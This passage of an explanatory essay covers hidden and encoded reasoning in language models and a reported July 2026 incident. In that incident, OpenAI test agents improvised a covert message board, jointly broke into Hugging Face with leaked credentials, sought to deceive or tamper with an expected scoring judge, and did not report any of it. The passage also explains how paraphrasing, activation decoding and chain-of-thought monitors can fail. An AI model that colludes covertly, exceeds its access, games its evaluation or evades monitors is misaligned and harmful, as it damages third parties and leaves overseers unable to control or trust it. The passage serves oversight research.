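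A more basic difficulty is that a signal need not be in the wording. A faithful paraphraser keeps the facts, the examples and usually their order, and any of these could carry information. Rewording the card player's letter, for example, would not change the number of flowers she mentions, which records her score. Anwar and colleagues list this as the main gap in the 2025 test. They credit the test with examining how a text affects behaviour and with needing no description of innocent text, but they say it can't detect a signal that survives paraphrasing. Roger had acknowledged the problem and guessed that current models did as little hidden reasoning in the meaning of their text as in its wording, but his experiment tested only the wording.

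An overseer can answer part of this objection by first planting known signals of several kinds, as Roger and Greenblatt did, and measuring which ones the paraphraser removes. Equal scores between the two copies are then good evidence against the kinds it removes. For other kinds, the overseer can measure Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap on the reworded text to check whether it still contains useful information that only the writer can read.

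### Decoding from internal activity

An overseer can try to remove a code by rewording the text or, with access to the model's internal workings, try to read the code. A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers, each producing a set of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. The model turns only the last layer's activations into a word. A technique called the logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer's activations, which shows the word the model would have written if it had stopped there.

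For *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Ching Fang and Samuel Marks trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, an openly available model, to reason in the ROT-13 cipher. The cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model still gave its final answers in English. They needed 85,500 training examples because none of the open models they tried could reason coherently in the cipher when simply asked to.

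They then gave the model 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps. For instance, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. In its encoded reasoning, the model named the right person 73.5 percent of the time and the right state 83.7 percent.

The model was writing in cipher, but its middle and later layers were still largely representing English words. The English translation of the word it was about to write showed up most clearly around layer 58. Fang and Marks built an automatic decoder on this:

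1. Read off the most likely word at layer 58 for every piece of the encoded text, and discard those in which the model has little confidence.
2. Drop repeated words.
3. Have a small language model turn the remaining words into readable English.

Another model graded the result against the true reasoning, which the researchers could recover by reversing the cipher. The decoder reconstructed much of this reasoning without information about the cipher or access to the original model. Discarding the uncertain words improved the grades significantly, but averaging over several neighbouring layers hardly helped.

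Decoding works on the model's internal computations, so in principle it could also expose a signal that survives rewording. But ROT-13 is about the easiest case, because each encoded word has exactly one English equivalent and the light training that taught the cipher probably left most of the model's processing of English intact. Fang and Marks point out that a code developed through reinforcement learning could be more complicated and might not correspond to English words at any layer. The encoded text was also plainly unreadable, so the overseer knew there was something to decode. If the reasoning were disguised as a letter about flowers, the middle layers might well contain words about flowers, and the overseer would have to notice the arithmetic among them.

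### Reasoning that the model never writes

Paraphrasing can restrict the reasoning a model does through its text, but not the reasoning it does before writing each word or word-piece. Before each one, the model can take only as many steps in sequence as it has layers. To think for longer, it has to write something down and read it back. Roger and Greenblatt described the danger of encoded reasoning in these terms. A model with 80 layers can take 80 steps before it writes anything, but it could take up to 80,000 while writing 1,000 word-pieces, and steganography would let it hide that longer reasoning from readers.

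Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its pre-release tests show that several properties needed for monitoring AI agents are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one test, models had to solve maths problems without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models had solved would take the student about 6.

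This can happen without developers aiming for it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word-piece as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with certain design changes. The first stage of training teaches models to predict text well, so ordinary progress tends to make written reasoning less necessary. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

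One such design change would be to run the data through the same layers several times before producing a word, which adds steps without adding text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra works this way, and asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in their models. OpenAI has already done so. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier helped write a 2025 paper that asked developers to report on this kind of design change.

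Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for how much information it gives about the model's output. This training uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In principle, though, reasoning in a private code can contain as much information about the output as plain reasoning, so an overseer would still have to check that other readers can use it.

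Training of this kind encourages a model to write down what it is doing but can't make the model depend on what it writes. Unwritten reasoning also weakens the paraphrase-and-distil test. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was informative because models did so badly without written reasoning. If a later model solves 80 percent of the problems without written reasoning and 85 percent with it, two copies of it will score almost the same whether they are trained on the original reasoning or the paraphrased version. The test would then detect no encoded reasoning, even though most of the model's reasoning was never written down and so couldn't be paraphrased.

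## Isolated agents that found each other, July 2026

Researchers designed the experiments on hidden signals and paraphrasing, so they knew what to look for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages during a test without being asked. About 1,200 agents used this channel, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

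OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had worked on the 2023 paraphrasing experiments. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August.

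### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

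On 7 July, OpenAI began running these tests with tens of thousands of agents, some of which had enough budget to work for days. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but they all installed software from the same internal service. Agents with impossible tasks explored the service for a way out, noticed traces of other agents and found that they could create folders there. They wrote messages in the folder names. This fits the old definition of a covert channel because the service was not meant to carry messages.

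The channel was also fast. Agents used it to send files in fragments. The two fragments that Wijk and colleagues print each contain 180 characters from an alphabet of 64, or 1,080 bits. If those are typical, the roughly 970,000 fragments sent by the end of 13 July carried about a billion bits, an average of 2,400 bits per second. In the Orange Book, 100 bits per second counts as a high rate. Millen's 512-bit key would leak in about a fifth of a second at the channel's average rate.

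### From 8 to 13 July

Wijk and colleagues give this sequence, with times in UTC:

- 8 July: At about 23:00, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within an hour, another agent suggested a way to compute the flag for any task. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- 9 July: A new agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others.
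- 10 July: An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for the rest.
- 11 July: The same agent made Hugging Face's servers disclose files. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and by the afternoon they were running commands on the company's machines. About 60 percent of the messages and files then concerned the attack.
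- 12 July: At about 01:30, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was.
- 13 July: Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. By the end of the day, the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board since 8 July had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in total.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

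Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another in the same service since May, when one asked whether anybody had a file it was missing. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents were using the service as an "improvised message board" during an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The service broke down under the load in early July. OpenAI rebuilt it and erased the old messages, but the agents had a new board within a day of the tests resuming.

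OpenAI thinks its models picked up this habit in training. It trains them to work in teams using an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to improvise a channel when the tool was switched off, which training then reinforced. The July board is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that isolated AIs will find one another by reasoning alone. It better supports Motwani and colleagues' concern that training can leave copies of a model with a shared convention their overseers don't know about.

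### A judge that did not exist

Once the agents could compute any flag, they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that another model would judge their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with this judge, though as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check. Agents that had already seen their computed flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the judge to find it in their transcripts and disqualify them whatever they did next.

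Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this judge worked. They had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scoring, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers. When asked for one main motive per agent, it picked information about the scoring for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

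OpenAI describes the same attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The investigators' explanation better fits the fact that the agents could already compute the flags. But the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something worth sharing.

### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

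The agent that took over on 9 July quickly began to delegate. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents also claimed ownership of shared resources and announced holds and vetoes, with mixed results. One agent posted a countdown before replacing a teammate's missing file. Another gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when no one responded.

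By 13 July, the agents could no longer be sure who had written each message. One admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Nineteen agents then published cryptographic keys and signed a total of 429 messages, seeking the same assurance about authorship that Simmons's prisoners had wanted for their letters. At least one agent accepted a signature without checking it.

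The group could also learn things that no agent could learn alone. An agent was scored only after it had submitted its answer and stopped running, so it could never use what it might have learned from its own scoring. But it could arrange for that information to reach the others. This experiment and others could ruin the task of the agent that volunteered, so the coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk.

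One recruit promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The recruit seems to have gone ahead, and mentioned fairness in its reasoning. An agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to give up its chance, but eventually decided "Sacrifice rational." A third volunteered for a test that might crash it, promised to report back and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

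The first two thought they had little to lose because they were unlikely to pass anyway. The agent that had proposed the scoring experiments was due to take its own turn, but it withdrew minutes before submitting because it put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20 percent and the likely benefit at under 5 percent. Even so, the investigators noticed no agents that took from the group while avoiding shared work, and most agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

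### Joining and refusing

Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Other agents' participation had become a reason to join, although none of them had permission either.

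The investigators describe one agent that worked out that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and refused any part in what it called malicious activity. Another agent kept using credentials it had no right to but would not delete or restart the company's machines.

A third agent found that it could send email and asked the board for permission to send a researcher a polite request for access to a dataset. The agent that had found the credentials vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed. The agents were breaking into a company's servers, but they refused to try persuading a person, the method that had dominated the boxing debates.

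No agent reported the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Drexler had argued that each extra participant gives a plot another chance to fail, but none of the 1,200 participants here informed on the others. If they had decided independently, this would suggest that each had less than about a 0.25 percent chance of reporting. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, and nobody had made reporting their job or rewarded them for it. The incident is therefore only weak evidence about how AI reviewers would behave if their job were to report.

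### Readable messages in an unwatched place

One agent called the board "a covert mailbox among agents", but the agents did hardly anything to disguise it. The messages were in abbreviated English, full of technical shorthand, and didn't imitate the names of real software packages. The agents started them with "zz" so that they would appear at the top of the usual tool's listing, which showed folders in reverse alphabetical order. A writer using steganography would have tried to make the messages inconspicuous. Cachin's warden could have detected these without statistics, because an innocent user would almost never create folders with such names.

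The files were harder to read, mostly because the agents had compressed them and encoded them in a standard format for sending. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified, and the rest were incomplete or corrupted. Only 28 of the decoded files were in a format that encryption software produces.

The agents' short messages were the closest thing to a private code. The agents often immediately understood messages that seemed to give too little context for a stranger to follow, possibly because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. By Anwar and colleagues' definition, such a message could have a positive steganographic gap even though its writer wasn't trying to hide anything. Nobody has measured whether these messages had one.

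Paraphrasing would have done little against this channel, because a request for help with an impossible task is just as useful after rewording. Rewording would have broken the encoded files, but the agents could still have described their discoveries in plain words. An overseer also has to know that a channel exists before paraphrasing its messages, and OpenAI had set up this service to deliver software.

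Stricter rules about package names would have slowed the agents' communication but not stopped it. If agents could request only real packages but could still see one another's requests, each choice from a million packages would carry log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, so a few dozen requests would be plenty for agreeing on a plan. Giving each agent a separate copy of the service would close this channel, but not any others they might find. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, left by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their developers had meant them only to read the web, the kind of access Yudkowsky had warned about in 2002.

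Reading what the agents wrote would probably have worked better. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and the outside investigators found no agents that tried to disguise their reasoning. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. In June, staff had found an earlier message board and let the run continue.

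The agents also had little reason to hide from people. They worked hard to deceive the automated judge and evade security software, but rarely considered how to avoid human readers. Their openness doesn't show what the same models would do if they expected a person to read their messages.

### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had first offered two days, then invited them back when they said their data had gaps. Their early set of about 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. With the extra days, they could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the final set. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

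OpenAI chose the dates the outside investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's response, and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact anything not already public and allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about the text.

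The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This was untrusted monitoring in practice, because the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

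The investigators found no sign that either analysis agent had deliberately misled them, but they could not rule it out. Leniency like this could hide a lot even without collusion, so the findings that agents seldom tried to deceive people and seldom tried to report one another are less certain than the message counts.

Critics objected that a company under investigation should not choose the questions, edit the result and decide whether the investigators may return. Some also thought it reckless to let a model analyse the behaviour of its own copies. Others gave OpenAI credit for extending the visits and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts, which is more than outsiders usually get.

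The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigators to be able to run every model involved, search the training data and trace the behaviour to its causes, which could take weeks or months. But in August, the three investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.
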